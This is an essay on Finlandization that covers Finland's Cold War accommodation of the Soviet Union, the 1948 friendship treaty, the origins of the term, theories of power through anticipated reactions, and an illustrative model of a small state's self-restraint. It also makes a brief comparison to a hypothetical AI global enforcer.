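# Finlandization: formal independence under a dominant power's expected reactions

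## Finland, the Soviet Union and the word Finlandization

Finlandization describes a smaller state that keeps its formal independence but adjusts its policy and public life to a powerful neighbour's expected reactions. The word comes from Finland's relations with the Soviet Union during the Cold War. Finland kept its elections, market economy and army, and never joined the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet military alliance in Eastern Europe. But Finnish presidents, party leaders, editors and publishers thought hard about how the Soviet leadership would react to what they did, and they often held back without anyone in Moscow telling them to. Historians, and Finns generally, still disagree about how much of that restraint the country needed.

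Geography explains a good deal of Finlandization. Finland and the Soviet Union shared a border of about 1,300 kilometres, and Leningrad, the Soviet Union's second-largest city, lay close to its southern end. In October 1939, Stalin told a Finnish delegation, "We can do nothing about our geography" (quoted in Arter, 2022, *From Finlandisation and post-Finlandisation to the end of Finlandisation*). Finland then had 3.8 million people, and the Soviet Union had 193 million.

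### Two wars and the peace terms

Finland belonged to Sweden for about seven centuries and became a self-governing grand duchy of the Russian Empire in 1809. It declared independence in December 1917. In the autumn of 1939, weeks after the Nazi-Soviet Pact had put Finland and the three Baltic republics in the Soviet sphere of influence, Stalin's government asked all four for military bases and treaties. It also wanted Finland to move its frontier back on the Karelian isthmus, give up islands in the approaches to Leningrad, and lease the Hanko peninsula, at the mouth of the Gulf of Finland, for thirty years. The Baltic governments agreed to the Soviet demands. Finland offered part of what Stalin asked for but refused to lease Hanko, and the Red Army attacked on 30 November.

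The Winter War ended in March 1940 with Finland beaten but unoccupied. Singleton's *The Myth of 'Finlandisation'* (1981), which is friendly to Finnish policy, puts the Finnish dead at 25,000. Finland gave up 3.3 million hectares in Karelia and the Arctic and had to lease Hanko after all. The state had to resettle some 436,000 people who fled the lost districts, about 12 per cent of the population. Later in 1940 the Soviet Union absorbed the Baltic republics, which had complied with its demands, and Finns could see that resistance had perhaps spared them the same fate. Holmila and Ahonen (2022) argue in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* that Finland had bargaining power with Stalin after 1944 only because it had fought so well before.

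Finland feared another Soviet attack and moved closer to Germany. It gave German troops transit rights, held military talks with Germany, and in June 1941 entered the war against the Soviet Union on Germany's side. Finns call this second war the Continuation War. By the summer of 1944 Germany and Finland were losing, and a new Finnish government signed an armistice in September. The Paris peace treaty of 10 February 1947 made the terms permanent.

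The peace terms were hard. Finland did not recover the territory it had lost in 1940, and it also lost the Arctic port of Petsamo. The Soviet Union gave up Hanko but took a fifty-year lease on a base at Porkkala, thirty kilometres west of Helsinki. The treaty text in the National Library of New Zealand set the rent at five million Finnish marks a year. Finland had to drive some 200,000 German soldiers out of Lapland, limit its forces to 34,400 soldiers, 4,500 sailors and 3,000 airmen, and deliver goods worth $300 million in reparations. By Singleton's figures, reparations took 80 per cent of Finland's exports in the first year.

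There were also political terms. An Allied Control Commission under the Soviet politician Andrei Zhdanov supervised the country until September 1947. Finland had to legalise its Communist Party, and it put eight wartime leaders on trial. The US Library of Congress's Country Studies volume on Finland describes careful compliance with the terms as the first test of a new policy of reconciliation and as the reason Finland regained its sovereignty. Article 8 of the peace treaty (available in the New Zealand archive Papers Past) dealt with organisations "conducting propaganda hostile to the Soviet Union", but had no clause on what newspapers could print.

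The Red Army did not stay in Finland, except at Porkkala. Ekedahl (1972), in *"Finlandization" in Action*, a study for the US Central Intelligence Agency, considered this vital to Finland's later freedom. She also described Finns as deeply disillusioned with the West, which had sent no meaningful help in 1939–40 and did little to soften Soviet demands after 1944. If that reading is right, Finns adjusted both to what the Soviet Union might do and to the expectation that no one else would help them.

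### Three presidents

Finland's 1919 constitution put the president in charge of foreign relations and set no limit on the number of six-year terms, so individual presidents shaped policy towards Moscow to an unusual degree. Three presidents held office between 1946 and the end of the Soviet Union.

Juho Kusti Paasikivi (president 1946–1956) was a conservative banker and anti-communist who had spent his life arguing for compromise with whoever ruled Russia. He had favoured accommodation with the Tsar's government before the First World War. In 1939 he recommended giving in to some of Stalin's demands, and he later opposed entering the Continuation War. His policy, the "Paasikivi line", was based on the premise that the Soviet Union had real security interests in Finland and that Finland would be prudent to respect them. Finland could give way on inessentials, provided it set a limit to its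 concessions.

Urho Kekkonen (president 1956–1982), of the Agrarian Party, had been a strong nationalist who could not bring himself to vote for the peace of March 1940. But in December 1943 he told an audience in Stockholm that Finland's future lay in "good neighbourliness" with its hereditary enemy. Soviet approval was one of his main political assets as president. (Some accounts end his presidency in 1981, when illness kept him from his duties.) Mauno Koivisto (1982–1994), a Social Democrat, inherited the arrangement and was in office when it ended.

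### The treaty of 1948

The legal basis of the relationship was the Finnish-Soviet Agreement of Friendship, Cooperation and Mutual Assistance (FCMA in English, YYA in Finnish), in force from 1948 to 1992. Soviet envoys had already proposed a defence alliance in 1938 and 1939, and in January 1945 Gustaf Mannerheim, Finland's wartime commander and by then its president, drafted a pact himself. According to mannerheim.fi, a site on his life, he reasoned that if some such agreement was inevitable it should at least be a good one, and he limited Soviet assistance to attacks on Finland, or on the Soviet Union through Finland. Stalin would not discuss it before the general peace.

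Three years later Stalin did want to discuss it, but on other terms. According to the Finnish historian Kimmo Rentola's *YYA and the fear of a coup in spring 1948*, Soviet diplomats spent the autumn and winter trying to get Paasikivi to come to Moscow and ask for a pact, which would have let Stalin dictate its contents. Paasikivi stayed at home, so Stalin had to move first. He wrote on 22 February 1948, the same week that Communists were taking power in Czechoslovakia. His *Letter to the State President of Finland, Paasikivi* (Stalin, 1948) proposed a treaty "like the Hungarian-Soviet and Rumanian-Soviet treaties" and offered to send negotiators to Helsinki if that was more convenient.

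Paasikivi deliberately delayed the negotiations. He consulted the parliamentary groups, agreed to talks only on 9 March, insisted that parliament approve the result, and sent a delegation while he stayed in Helsinki, so that every concession had to wait for his approval. On 26 March the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, told the Finnish prime minister that a Finnish draft could serve as the basis. The two sides signed on 6 April.

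The treaty is short. Its preamble notes Finland's desire to remain outside the conflicting interests of the great powers.

- Article 1: if Germany, or a state allied with Germany, attacks Finland, or attacks the Soviet Union through Finland, then Finland will fight to repel the attack "true to its obligations as an independent state". It fights within its own frontiers, if necessary with Soviet help or jointly with Soviet forces, and the two governments must agree on that help.
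- Article 2: the parties confer if the threat of such an attack is established.
- Article 3: both affirm the aims of the United Nations.
- Article 4: neither joins an alliance directed against the other.
- Article 5: they develop economic and cultural relations.
- Article 6: they respect each other's sovereignty and do not interfere in each other's internal affairs.
- Article 7: they act in line with the principles of the United Nations.
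- Article 8: the treaty runs for ten years in the first instance.

The parties later extended the treaty in 1955, 1970 and 1983, by twenty years each time. Korhonen (1973), in *Treaty of Friendship, Cooperation and Mutual Assistance*, points out that the two military articles are detailed while the rest are loose statements of principle. He was a senior official in the Finnish Foreign Ministry, so his article also presents the official view. He quotes Paasikivi's speech of 9 April 1948, in which the president told Finns that repelling an attack through Finland was first their own responsibility and only second a Soviet concern. Holmila and Ahonen report that Finland's officers went further and read the treaty as a duty to defend Finnish territory against anyone, including an attacker from the east.

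Romania had signed its own treaty with Moscow two months before Finland did, and it was one of the two models Stalin had in mind for the Finnish treaty. The Soviet embassy in London printed the Romanian text in Soviet News' *Treaty between Romania and the USSR* (1948), which makes it easy to compare the two treaties.

| | Finland, 6 April 1948 | Romania, 4 February 1948 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger for military action | Attack by Germany or its ally on Finland, or on the Soviet Union through Finland | Hostilities anywhere between either party and Germany or a state united with it |
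| Form of help | Finland fights inside its own borders; Soviet help by mutual agreement | Each party helps the other immediately, with all means at its disposal |
| Consultation | When the threat of such an attack is established | On all important international problems that concern both |
| Hostile alliances | Neither party may join one | Neither party may join one |
| Internal affairs | Pledge of non-interference | Pledge of non-interference |
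| Great-power conflicts | Preamble notes Finland's wish to stay outside them | Nothing comparable |
| First term | 10 years | 20 years |

The fifth row shows that Romania had exactly the same promise of non-interference as Finland, but the promise did not protect Romania. The wording of Article 6 can hardly have been what kept Finland's internal affairs mostly Finnish. The differences that mattered were in the military clauses. Finland had no obligations if war broke out in Poland, for example, and it had no standing duty to clear its foreign policy with Moscow. Korhonen also lists an obligation to defend socialism among the duties of the Eastern bloc states, though the Romanian text of 1948 has no such clause.

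Rentola attributes Stalin's willingness to settle for less mainly to the weeks that Paasikivi's delays had used up. Western governments reacted quickly to the events in Prague, and on 17 March Britain, France and the Benelux countries signed a defence pact. Pressing Finland too hard might have driven Sweden towards the West. Stalin's quarrel with Yugoslavia and the dispute over Germany were also getting worse. Soviet intelligence had reported that two leading Finnish generals thought their country would have to side with the Soviet Union in a major war anyway, which made a weaker treaty easier to accept. Rentola believes a communist seizure of power in Helsinki would have required substantial military action, which Stalin was unwilling to take when a tolerable agreement was within reach. According to the Library of Congress volume, too, Paasikivi had left Stalin a choice between compromise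 and force. He had also called troops into Helsinki as a precaution, although it is not clear that a coup was imminent.

Article 2 was the clause that mattered most afterwards. It left open who would establish that a threat existed, and consultations could have brought Soviet officers into Finnish planning during an East-West crisis. Arter sees Finlandization at its core as an effort to prevent these consultations. The surest way was to give the Soviet leadership no grounds for requesting them. It did request them once, in 1961, but Kekkonen persuaded Nikita Khrushchev to drop the request.

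### Was Finland neutral?

Finnish governments said the treaty was compatible with neutrality and based the claim on its preamble. The preamble is weak support, because it notes Finland's desire to stay out of conflicts without declaring the country neutral, and the first operative article committed Finland to fight on one side in one particular war. Arter adds that Finland had neither a legal basis for its neutrality, as Austria did, nor a long tradition of it, as Sweden did. Ekedahl wrote that the Finns hoped to secure their neutrality "by generally leaning to one side". Korhonen, by contrast, held that the treaty and neutrality were fully compatible, since Finland's only military obligation was to defend its own soil. On the text alone he has a case, because a neutral state has to defend its territory anyway, but the provision for joint defence with one named great power against a named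 enemy weakens it.

Western governments accepted Finland's neutrality more readily than the Soviet Union did, although the Soviet opinion mattered most to Finland's safety. Holmila and Ahonen find that Western governments had come to accept Finnish neutrality as genuine by the 1960s, while Soviet leaders did not truly regard Finland as neutral until the late 1970s at the earliest. Arter thinks they never really did.

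### The origin of the word

Accounts differ on the origin of the word Finlandization. Holmila and Ahonen trace it to the Austrian debates of the 1950s, when Austria was working out its neutral status. The historian Walter Laqueur writes in *A Postscript on Finlandization* that Austrian Foreign Minister Karl Gruber warned his government in 1953 against following Finland's example, but did not use the word. Aunesluoma's *Finlandization* (2022) credits West German journalists and academics of the 1960s.

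Most accounts credit the term to Richard Löwenthal, a political scientist at the Free University of Berlin, but they disagree about the year. Sariola, in *Finland and Finlandization*, says 1961, in the wake of the Berlin crisis. Singleton cites an article by Löwenthal in the December 1962 issue of the magazine Encounter, and calls him only one of the first academics to use the term. According to Laqueur, Löwenthal told Time magazine in 1974 that he had perhaps first used it in 1966, when the Warsaw Pact states proposed dissolving all military blocs. The best-supported date is 1962, because Singleton cites a printed article. If that citation is right, Löwenthal misremembered the date by a few years. The Austrian claim is compatible with 1962, since the comparison with Finland was probably in circulation for several years before the noun caught on.

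A quarrel inside West Germany made the word famous. Willy Brandt, the Social Democrat who became chancellor in 1969, pursued a policy of normalising relations with the Soviet Union and its allies, known as *Ostpolitik*. His conservative opponents needed a name for where it might lead. Aunesluoma explains that there was already discussion of how Soviet influence over West Germany would grow without an invasion if American troops left. Finland was the example of a country in that condition, and in 1972 the Bavarian conservative Franz Josef Strauss cited it as a warning. The newspapers *Die Welt* and *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* made the same argument. British conservatives also used it. Singleton found a columnist in the *Sunday Telegraph* predicting that a government under the Labour politician Tony Benn would go along with Soviet plans to Finlandize Europe.

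Finns resented such criticism early on. In November 1968 the Centre Party's paper *Suomenmaa* complained that disparaging remarks about Finnish foreign policy came from West Germany more than from anywhere else. In the early 1970s the American ambassador in Bonn used the word "Finlandization" in a radio interview, and two days later the Foreign Ministry in Helsinki summoned a US diplomat to express concern. The embassy's *Telegram From the Embassy in Finland to the Department of State* advised that the ambassador's comment was apt and that nobody owed the Finns an explanation.

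Holmila and Ahonen conclude that the term reveals more about the anxieties of the West Germans who first used it than about Soviet or Finnish policy. That seems right about the term's origins, but the word may still describe something real. Ekedahl, writing in the year of Strauss's warning, complained that people used it loosely for a vague drift of Western Europe into neutrality, and she examined Finland itself. She found that the country ran its own affairs and chose its own leaders, but only within limits, and that its people had grown used to accepting a high level of Soviet influence without asking what the Soviet Union would do in a given case. Kekkonen eventually tried to make the word less pejorative. In 1977 he said publicly that if Finlandization meant political compromise with the Soviet Union, then all of Finland's post-war foreign policy had been Finlandized, and that Finns were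 satisfied with the results.

### Two Finnish words for it

Some of the argument is about grammar, because Finnish has two nouns where English and German have one. *Suomettaminen* comes from a transitive verb and means Finlandizing another country, while *suomettuminen* comes from an intransitive verb and means becoming Finlandized. The historian Suvi Kansikas gave each a precise sense, and Arter builds his account on her distinction. *Suomettaminen* is a great power's strategy to influence a small neighbour's politics, narrow its room for manoeuvre and undermine its sovereignty. *Suomettuminen* is preventive diplomacy by the small state, which tries to preserve its independence by anticipating the great power's adverse reactions.

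A dominant power's strategy and a smaller country's anticipation of its reactions can occur together, and in Finland they did, but they require different evidence. Showing a Soviet strategy requires knowing what Soviet leaders intended, and Arter notes that the Soviet records of the Brezhnev era remain out of reach. The evidence of Finnish anticipation is in Finland, in diaries, editorial offices and cabinet negotiations. The two explanations also assign blame differently, so Finns discussing the same unpublished book may disagree about whether the Soviet Union Finlandized the country or the country Finlandized itself.

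The definition at the head of this section follows the second sense but extends beyond diplomacy to public life at home. Singleton quotes another definition that also covers life at home, though not very consistently. Under that definition, a Finlandized country has limited authority over its foreign policy and almost complete authority over its internal affairs, yet is subservient in its political, economic and cultural life, including theatre and literature.

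### Timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 1917 | Finland declares independence from Russia |
| November 1939 – March 1940 | Winter War |
| June 1941 – September 1944 | Continuation War, ending in an armistice |
| March 1946 | Paasikivi becomes president |
| February 1947 | Paris peace treaty |
| 6 April 1948 | Finland and the Soviet Union sign the treaty of friendship |
| 1956 | The Soviet Union hands back Porkkala; Kekkonen becomes president |
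| 1958 and 1961 | Two crises in relations with Moscow |
| 1969–1972 | West German conservatives use "Finlandization" against Brandt |
| 1975 | Helsinki hosts the closing summit of the European security conference |
| 1982 | Koivisto becomes president |
| 1989–1991 | Finnish and Soviet negotiators work out an end to the treaty, a process that Kansikas (2017), in *Dismantling the Soviet Security System*, reconstructs |
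| January 1992 | A new agreement with Russia replaces the 1948 treaty |
| 1995 | Finland joins the European Union |
| May 2022 | Finland applies to join NATO after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine |

Finland's case has recently gained new interest because of proposals for a superintelligent global enforcer, a hypothetical AI system far more capable than humans that would police some worldwide limits and leave other matters to states. Every country would then be in the position Finland was in, formally independent beside a power it could not hope to resist.

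## Theory: how an expected reaction restrains a state without any intervention

Finland never applied to join NATO during the Cold War. Its leaders knew that the Soviet leadership opposed the alliance, so Moscow did not need to order them to stay out. Political scientists had described this kind of influence before the Cold War started, mostly in parliaments and city governments, and later extended the idea to relations between states.

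### The rule of anticipated reactions

The political scientist Carl Friedrich gave the best-known early statement of this idea in *Constitutional Government and Politics* (1937). He argued that influence leaves few traces because people adjust beforehand. They work out how a king, a parliament or the public would react to a move, and drop the moves that would cause trouble. To an outsider, they seem to be doing what they wanted to do all along.

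Friedrich took his example from the British Foreign Office. Someone once asked Sir Eyre Crowe, a senior official there, how much public opinion influenced British foreign policy. Crowe could think of one case, a dispute over Venezuela, in which opinion had forced the Foreign Office to change course. Friedrich thought reversals were the wrong thing to count, because officials discussed almost daily how Parliament and the public would react to this or that step. They usually guessed right, so they seldom had to reverse themselves. Before the First World War the foreign secretary, Lord Grey, put off declaring that Britain would fight beside France and Russia, because he believed the Liberal public's reaction would bring down the cabinet. Some politicians of the time blamed the war on this delay, which the public had caused without doing anything.

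Friedrich drew his "rule of anticipated reactions" from this. If a person or group got even one decision reversed, they probably have influence throughout the setting. One visible reversal is a sign of many unseen adjustments, so the crises of 1958 and 1961 between Finland and the Soviet Union would be evidence of Soviet influence on many other Finnish decisions over four decades. But Friedrich offered no way to estimate how much hidden influence goes with one reversal. And officials who always anticipate the reaction correctly produce no reversals, so the rule cannot be applied where influence is most complete.

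The sociologists Samuel and Zelditch (1986), in *Expectations, Shared Awareness, and Power*, list four sources of expectations: direct experience, reports from a third party, experience with similar people, and upbringing in a tradition. They were writing about individuals, but Finland had all four. It had fought the Soviet Union twice, its envoys sent back reports from Moscow, it had seen what happened to the Baltic republics, and by the 1960s it had the Paasikivi line. Samuel and Zelditch built their theory partly to explain why, as power becomes established, the same resources seem to bring more compliance while stated wishes, threats and penalties become rarer. They took this pattern from their own observations, and it fits Ekedahl's picture of Finns who had grown used to Soviet influence.

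A state can be restrained by how it expects a third country to react, even if that country has said nothing. Holsti (1964), in *The Concept of Power in the Study of International Relations*, imagines an Indian government that wants American weapons but does not ask for them because Pakistan might then arm as well. In this example, Pakistan influences India without sending a message or even trying to influence it. Sweden had a similar effect on Stalin in 1948, if the historian Rentola is right that Stalin held back partly for fear of pushing the Swedes towards the West.

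The stronger side may also anticipate reactions and adjust its demands to what the weaker side will accept. In *Decisions and Nondecisions*, the political scientists Bachrach and Baratz (1963) point out that getting every bill through Congress does not show that a president has power over it if the president sends only bills it will pass. Similarly, many Soviet requests granted by Finland would be little evidence of Soviet power over Finland if Soviet diplomats asked only for what they expected to get.

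### The second face of power

Bachrach and Baratz were arguing with Robert Dahl, whose book *Who Governs?* (1961) examined power in New Haven, Connecticut. Dahl looked at decisions on urban redevelopment, schools and party nominations, and he judged people influential if they got proposals adopted or blocked. Bachrach and Baratz replied that this was only one "face" of power. The second face consists in keeping an issue from reaching the point of decision in the first place. (David Baldwin, in *The Faces of Power Revisited*, defends Dahl here. He notes that the critics went after one of the book's six measures of influence, and that Dahl himself had discussed suppressed issues.)

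They called the process "nondecision-making". Their example is a small American town that two sociologists had studied under the name Springdale. The school administrators there had real grievances but kept quiet because they knew that rural values prevailed, that the town liked to settle everything by unanimous vote, and that its leaders could and often did use their power against people like them. The administrators had decided to stay silent, but nobody had ruled on their complaint, so a researcher who read only the town's decisions would never learn that it existed.

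No major party in Cold War Finland proposed NATO membership, so parliament never voted it down. The lack of a vote does not show that nobody had power over the question. Later critics called that inference the "exercise fallacy", which Parietti (2015), in *On the Concept of Power*, explains as recognising power only when someone visibly uses it.

Still, Bachrach and Baratz's definition of power does not fit Finland very well. They say A has power over B if the two want different things and B complies for fear that A will take away something B values more than what it would gain by refusing. A must also make clear to B what it expects. Their standard example is an armed sentry who shouts "Halt". Finnish leaders often received no explicit demand and had to guess what the Soviet Union expected, so on a strict reading much of Finlandization would not count as power.

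### Power as causation by preferences

In 1957 Dahl defined power, roughly, as A's ability to get B to do what B would otherwise not do, and he required some positive action by A and a demonstrable connection between A and B. His student Jack Nagel objected in *Some questions about the concept of power* (1968) that these conditions exclude influence through anticipated reactions. In *The Descriptive Analysis of Power* (1975), Nagel dropped the requirement of action and defined an actor as having power over an outcome when the actor's preferences about that outcome help to cause it. Dahl accepted the point and rewrote his own definition around A's preferences in 1976, which, as Baldwin recounts, allowed for Friedrich's rule of anticipated reactions.

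Finland's absence from NATO fits Nagel's definition. Soviet leaders preferred a Finland outside the alliance, and Finnish leaders believed that they did and would act on that preference, so Finnish governments did not apply. The Soviet preference was a cause of the outcome, and it worked through a Finnish belief without any Soviet act at the time. Actors can get what they prefer with even less effort. The political theorist Arash Abizadeh gives the example of men in a patriarchal society, who can often satisfy their aims where women cannot, sometimes without doing anything deliberate.

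The definition also forces its users to be specific. "X has power" is incomplete in the same way as "X causes", and Nagel insisted on asking "Power over what?". Baldwin's *Power and International Relations* answers by specifying which matters the power extends to, how many actors it covers, how reliably it works and what each side gives up. Soviet power was very reliable over Finnish alliance policy but presumably close to nil over Finnish income tax. Anticipated reactions also require about the least effort of any kind of influence, since the dominant power doesn't have to do anything when its neighbour restrains itself.

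Excess restraint is harder to classify. Bachrach and Baratz describe it in a footnote as "misanticipated reactions": someone grudgingly conforms to what he thinks another wants and later learns that he misjudged. They mention two ways of misjudging, and the difference matters a lot under Nagel's definition. A Finnish publisher might withhold a book that Soviet officials did want kept off the market, though they would never have punished him for publishing it. Their preference still caused the outcome, so they had power over it. Holsti's example is a bank robber with a toy pistol, whose influence over the clerk far exceeds his means. But if no Soviet official cared about the book, the publisher only imagined the wish he obeyed. No Soviet preference caused the outcome, so it was not Soviet power under Nagel's definition, even though the Finnish public still lost the book.

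### Why nobody can measure influence by counting interventions

In the sentry example, an unarmed man in uniform approaches, the sentry levels his gun and orders him to halt, and the man halts. He may have stopped out of fear. Or he may be a trained soldier who thinks everyone should obey sentries, and who would have stopped even if the sentry had been unarmed. In that case, Bachrach and Baratz deny that the sentry exerted power over him. A bystander sees the same thing either way, and in neither case does the sentry fire.

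A state that fully restrains itself and a state that agrees with its dominant neighbour both leave a record of no intervention. Some of what the Soviet Union got from Finland may have been what Finns wanted anyway. Sweden also stayed out of NATO, though no treaty tied it to Moscow. The political philosopher Brian Barry defined luck as getting what you want without trying, and measured an actor's power by how much opposition it could overcome. *Power and Luck* (2012) sets out his definitions. They need some care here, because a dominant power whose neighbour anticipates its wishes also gets its way without trying. Unlike a power that is only lucky, it would still get its way if the neighbour's own wishes changed.

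Asking whether the weaker side consented does not help much either. Kekkonen said in 1977 that Finns were satisfied with their foreign policy, but Friedrich had noted forty years earlier that a hold-up can also take place with the victim's "consent", which may hide heavy constraint. He suggested looking for outward signs, such as killings and confiscations for constraint, and voluntary gifts or public enthusiasm for consent. Judged by those signs, Finnish-Soviet relations after 1948 involved almost no constraint, which seems to me a reason to distrust the signs.

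Bachrach and Baratz anticipated the complaint that nobody can observe a non-event. They replied that a researcher can observe the grievance and the customs and interests that suppress it. They answered the charge that this would require reading minds by pointing out that courts routinely infer intent from conduct. They conceded that their approach was less workable than Dahl's. Applying it to Finland means searching private records for people who wrote down why they acted against their own wishes.

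Even good private evidence has limits, because people do not always know their own reasons. Bachrach and Baratz describe a young man who obeys a rich uncle and could not honestly say whether he admires the uncle or wants the inheritance. They also describe a Southern town whose white residents comply with a court's desegregation order. The officials fear contempt charges and the businessmen fear a boycott. Some moderates accept the court's reasoning, while others reject it but respect the court. Some residents follow the people they look up to, and most go along without much thought. One Finnish policy could have rested on as many motives, and a single Finn could easily have moved from prudence in 1948 to sincere approval by 1970.

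### A small model

A little arithmetic makes the problem sharper. The numbers below are invented for illustration and estimate nothing about Finland.

A state chooses its level of independence, x, from 0 (complete deference) to 1 (what it would do with no neighbour to worry about). Independence brings a benefit of 10(x − x²/2), which rises at a diminishing rate to 5 at x = 1. If x exceeds the intervention threshold, the dominant power intervenes and the state loses L. The state does not know this threshold and considers every value between 0.2 and 1 equally likely.

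For any x of at least 0.2, the chance of having crossed the threshold is (x − 0.2)/0.8. The state's expected payoff is therefore

10(x − x²/2) − L(x − 0.2)/0.8.

A little more independence adds 10(1 − x) in benefit and L/0.8 in expected loss. The best choice is where the two are equal, which gives

x = 1 − L/8.

With L = 5 the state chooses 0.375 and runs a risk of 0.175/0.8, or about 22 per cent. With L = 20 the formula gives −1.5, which is off the scale. The risk is zero at 0.2 and below, so the state has no reason to go lower. It chooses 0.2, and nobody punishes it. The same happens for any L of 6.4 or more.

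| Feared loss L | Chosen independence x | Risk as the state sees it | What happens if the true threshold is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | Intervention |
| 2 | 0.75 | 69% | Intervention |
| 5 | 0.375 | 22% | No intervention; excess restraint of 0.325 |
| 6.4 | 0.2 | 0% | No intervention; excess restraint of 0.5 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 0% | No intervention; excess restraint of 0.5 |

Interventions disappear as the feared loss grows, so a historian who measured influence by counting them would rank the most frightening neighbour as the least influential. The state behaves identically in the last two rows, so its conduct does not reveal how afraid it was. A state that got its greatest benefit at 0.2 would also choose 0.2, even if its neighbour were harmless or it had no neighbour.

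Excess restraint leaves the state with a benefit of 1.8 at 0.2, when it could have had 4.55 at 0.7 without intervention. The state never learns this, because it never tries anything between 0.2 and 0.7 and the dominant power has no reason to tell it. Much of the loss comes from the state's uncertainty about the threshold. The thresholds it considers possible average 0.6. If it knew the threshold was 0.6, it would go up to 0.6, but because it is uncertain and L = 20, it acts on the worst case. A dominant power that wants deference therefore has a motive to leave its limits unclear. Article 2 of the 1948 treaty left open who would establish that a threat existed, which could encourage restraint in this way whatever its drafters intended.

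The model leaves out a lot, including learning. If the state could choose again every year, it would learn nothing from a quiet year at 0.2, because it expected one under every threshold it considered possible. At 0.375 it would learn that the threshold is higher than that. But this narrows the range of possible thresholds and makes each further step riskier than before, so a state that looks only one year ahead would stay put. A more patient state would test the threshold. From 0.2, with L = 20, a small step brings a one-time expected loss of 25 per unit of independence and a gain of about 8 per unit every year, so the gains outweigh the loss after a little over three years. If the loss instead recurs every year, as it would under an occupation, the step is never worthwhile. Real powers also send milder signals, such as an angry note or a cancelled visit, from which a neighbour can learn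 something without suffering an intervention.

The model also has only one decision-maker, who gets the whole benefit and bears the whole loss. In an actual country, presidents, opposition leaders and editors hold different beliefs about the threshold and lose different amounts from restraint. A politician who gains from restraint has a motive to tell everyone else that the threshold is low, and they can hardly check whether it is.

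Finally, the model treats the threshold as fixed. In reality it depends on who rules in Moscow and how tense things are elsewhere, and possibly on how the smaller state behaved last time. Paasikivi hoped that concessions on inessentials would reassure the Soviet leadership, which would raise the threshold. His critics could argue that concessions teach a great power to expect more, which would lower it. The model can't be used to choose between these views, and even a general theory of how weak states adapt, such as the one the Danish political scientist Hans Mouritzen later developed, has to be checked against actual cases.

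### Is a state free if nobody touches it?

Suppose the state at 0.2 continues this way for forty years. It holds elections and collects its own taxes, and no foreign soldier ever enters its territory. Philosophers disagree about whether to call it free.

One tradition holds that freedom is the absence of interference. In Thomas Hobbes's version, which Bachrach and Baratz quote in a footnote, a man who throws his goods into the sea for fear that the ship will sink does so willingly and acts as a free man. On this view, each concession Finland made for fear of losing its independence was a free decision. The view has the advantage of clearly separating the question of whether anyone is stopping you from the question of whether you like your options.

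The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit defends a rival view that he traces to the Roman republic. For him, a person is unfree under domination, which means being subject to someone else's unchecked power to interfere, whether or not they use it. The usual example is a slave whose kindly master may never interfere but could at any time. Pettit applies the idea to countries in *A republican law of peoples*. He proposes that peoples with representative governments should each enjoy non-domination in relation to one another and to international bodies. He places this proposal between a utopian scheme of global justice and a bare rule against intervention.

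The two views differ most clearly over a country that restrains itself successfully. If freedom is just the absence of interference, and only the likelihood of interference reduces it, then the state that stops at 0.2 with no risk is freer than the bolder one at 0.375 with a 22 per cent risk. Each concession would make a state freer until no risk remained, which looks backwards. Pettit made a similar argument about individuals, against Isaiah Berlin, that people cannot make themselves free by ingratiating themselves with those who could stop them. A Finlandized state could be accused of the same ingratiation.

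Defenders of non-interference have a decent answer, developed by Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer. They say that a person's freedom depends on all of their options and the combinations among them, including those they never take up. A state that would suffer intervention at 0.8 lacks the option of acting at 0.8 and being left alone, even while it stays at 0.2. It is therefore less free, and this can be explained without the concept of domination.

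The model helps show where the two views still disagree. Suppose the true threshold was 0.7. On the Carter and Kramer view, the state was free to do anything up to 0.7 and was only mistaken about its freedom. On Pettit's view, it lacked freedom over the whole range, because its neighbour set the limit and could lower it at any time without anyone's consent. I find Pettit's description better for Finland, because the one Soviet request for military consultations came in 1961, during a crisis over Berlin in which Finns had no say.

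For Pettit, a stronger state's ability to interfere amounts to domination only if it is unchecked. Without that condition, most countries in history would count as dominated, and the term would not distinguish Finland's position from that of Canada, which the United States could invade, or Denmark, which Germany could presumably overrun. Allies, courts and the prospect of serious consequences can all restrain a stronger neighbour. As a rough test, Pettit has suggested asking whether peoples can speak frankly to one another without fear or deference. Canada openly announced in 2003 that it would not join the invasion of Iraq, whereas Finnish governments chose their words about Soviet invasions much more carefully.

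I think this reply mostly saves Pettit's account. But much of what protects Canada is American law, opinion and habit, none of which Canadians control, and a strict republican would have to call that the goodwill of a kindly master. It seems better to treat domination as a matter of degree, which depends on how much an intervention would harm the stronger state and on who can increase that harm. By that measure, Soviet domination of Finland was considerable but incomplete. Stalin could have taken Helsinki in 1948, but the Winter War had shown him that the Finns could inflict heavy losses.

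*The Domination of States* (2016) challenges Pettit's position that only representative states have a valid claim against domination from outside. Finland had elections and qualifies either way, whereas a one-party neighbour of the Soviet Union would have a claim only if Pettit is wrong. Finland raises a different difficulty for Pettit, who attributes the wrong to whoever holds the unchecked power. That fits restraint the dominant power actually required. It fits excess restraint less well, since the extra 0.5 in the model comes from the weaker state's beliefs, or from a politician who found those beliefs useful.

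### The threshold and the person who chose

None of this shows where the Soviet threshold lay. Historians can narrow the range, since the threshold was above any independent act that Moscow let pass at the time and below any that drew a serious Soviet reaction. Within that range they depend on evidence about Soviet intentions, much of which is still closed in Russian archives.

We also cannot tell from the theory who chose the restraint. The model's x could come from a president protecting the country, a party protecting its hold on office, or an editor who has never worked any other way. A president who keeps a rival out of government because Moscow would object appoints the same ministers as one who only claims that Moscow would object.

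## The diplomatic record: when Finland yielded and when it refused

One way to look for the Soviet threshold is to examine what happened when Finland refused. It did so several times between 1948 and 1978, and the Soviet Union never used force in response. Holmila and Ahonen conclude from this that Moscow retreated when Finns set limits, and that Finns set them far too rarely. Whether they are right depends on how hard the Soviet leadership pressed each time and what it got for backing down.

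### Paasikivi keeps a government, 1948–1950

In the spring of 1948 parliament censured the Communist interior minister, Yrjö Leino, over claims that he had illegally sent people to the Soviet Union and packed the security police with sympathisers. Paasikivi dismissed him. Strikes followed, including in the industries that produced war reparations. By Singleton's account, President Truman was among those who expected the Soviet Union to use the disruption as a pretext for intervening. The Soviet Union did not intervene. In the July election the Communists' electoral alliance, the Finnish People's Democratic League (SKDL), lost eleven seats, and the Social Democrat Karl-August Fagerholm formed a minority government without it.

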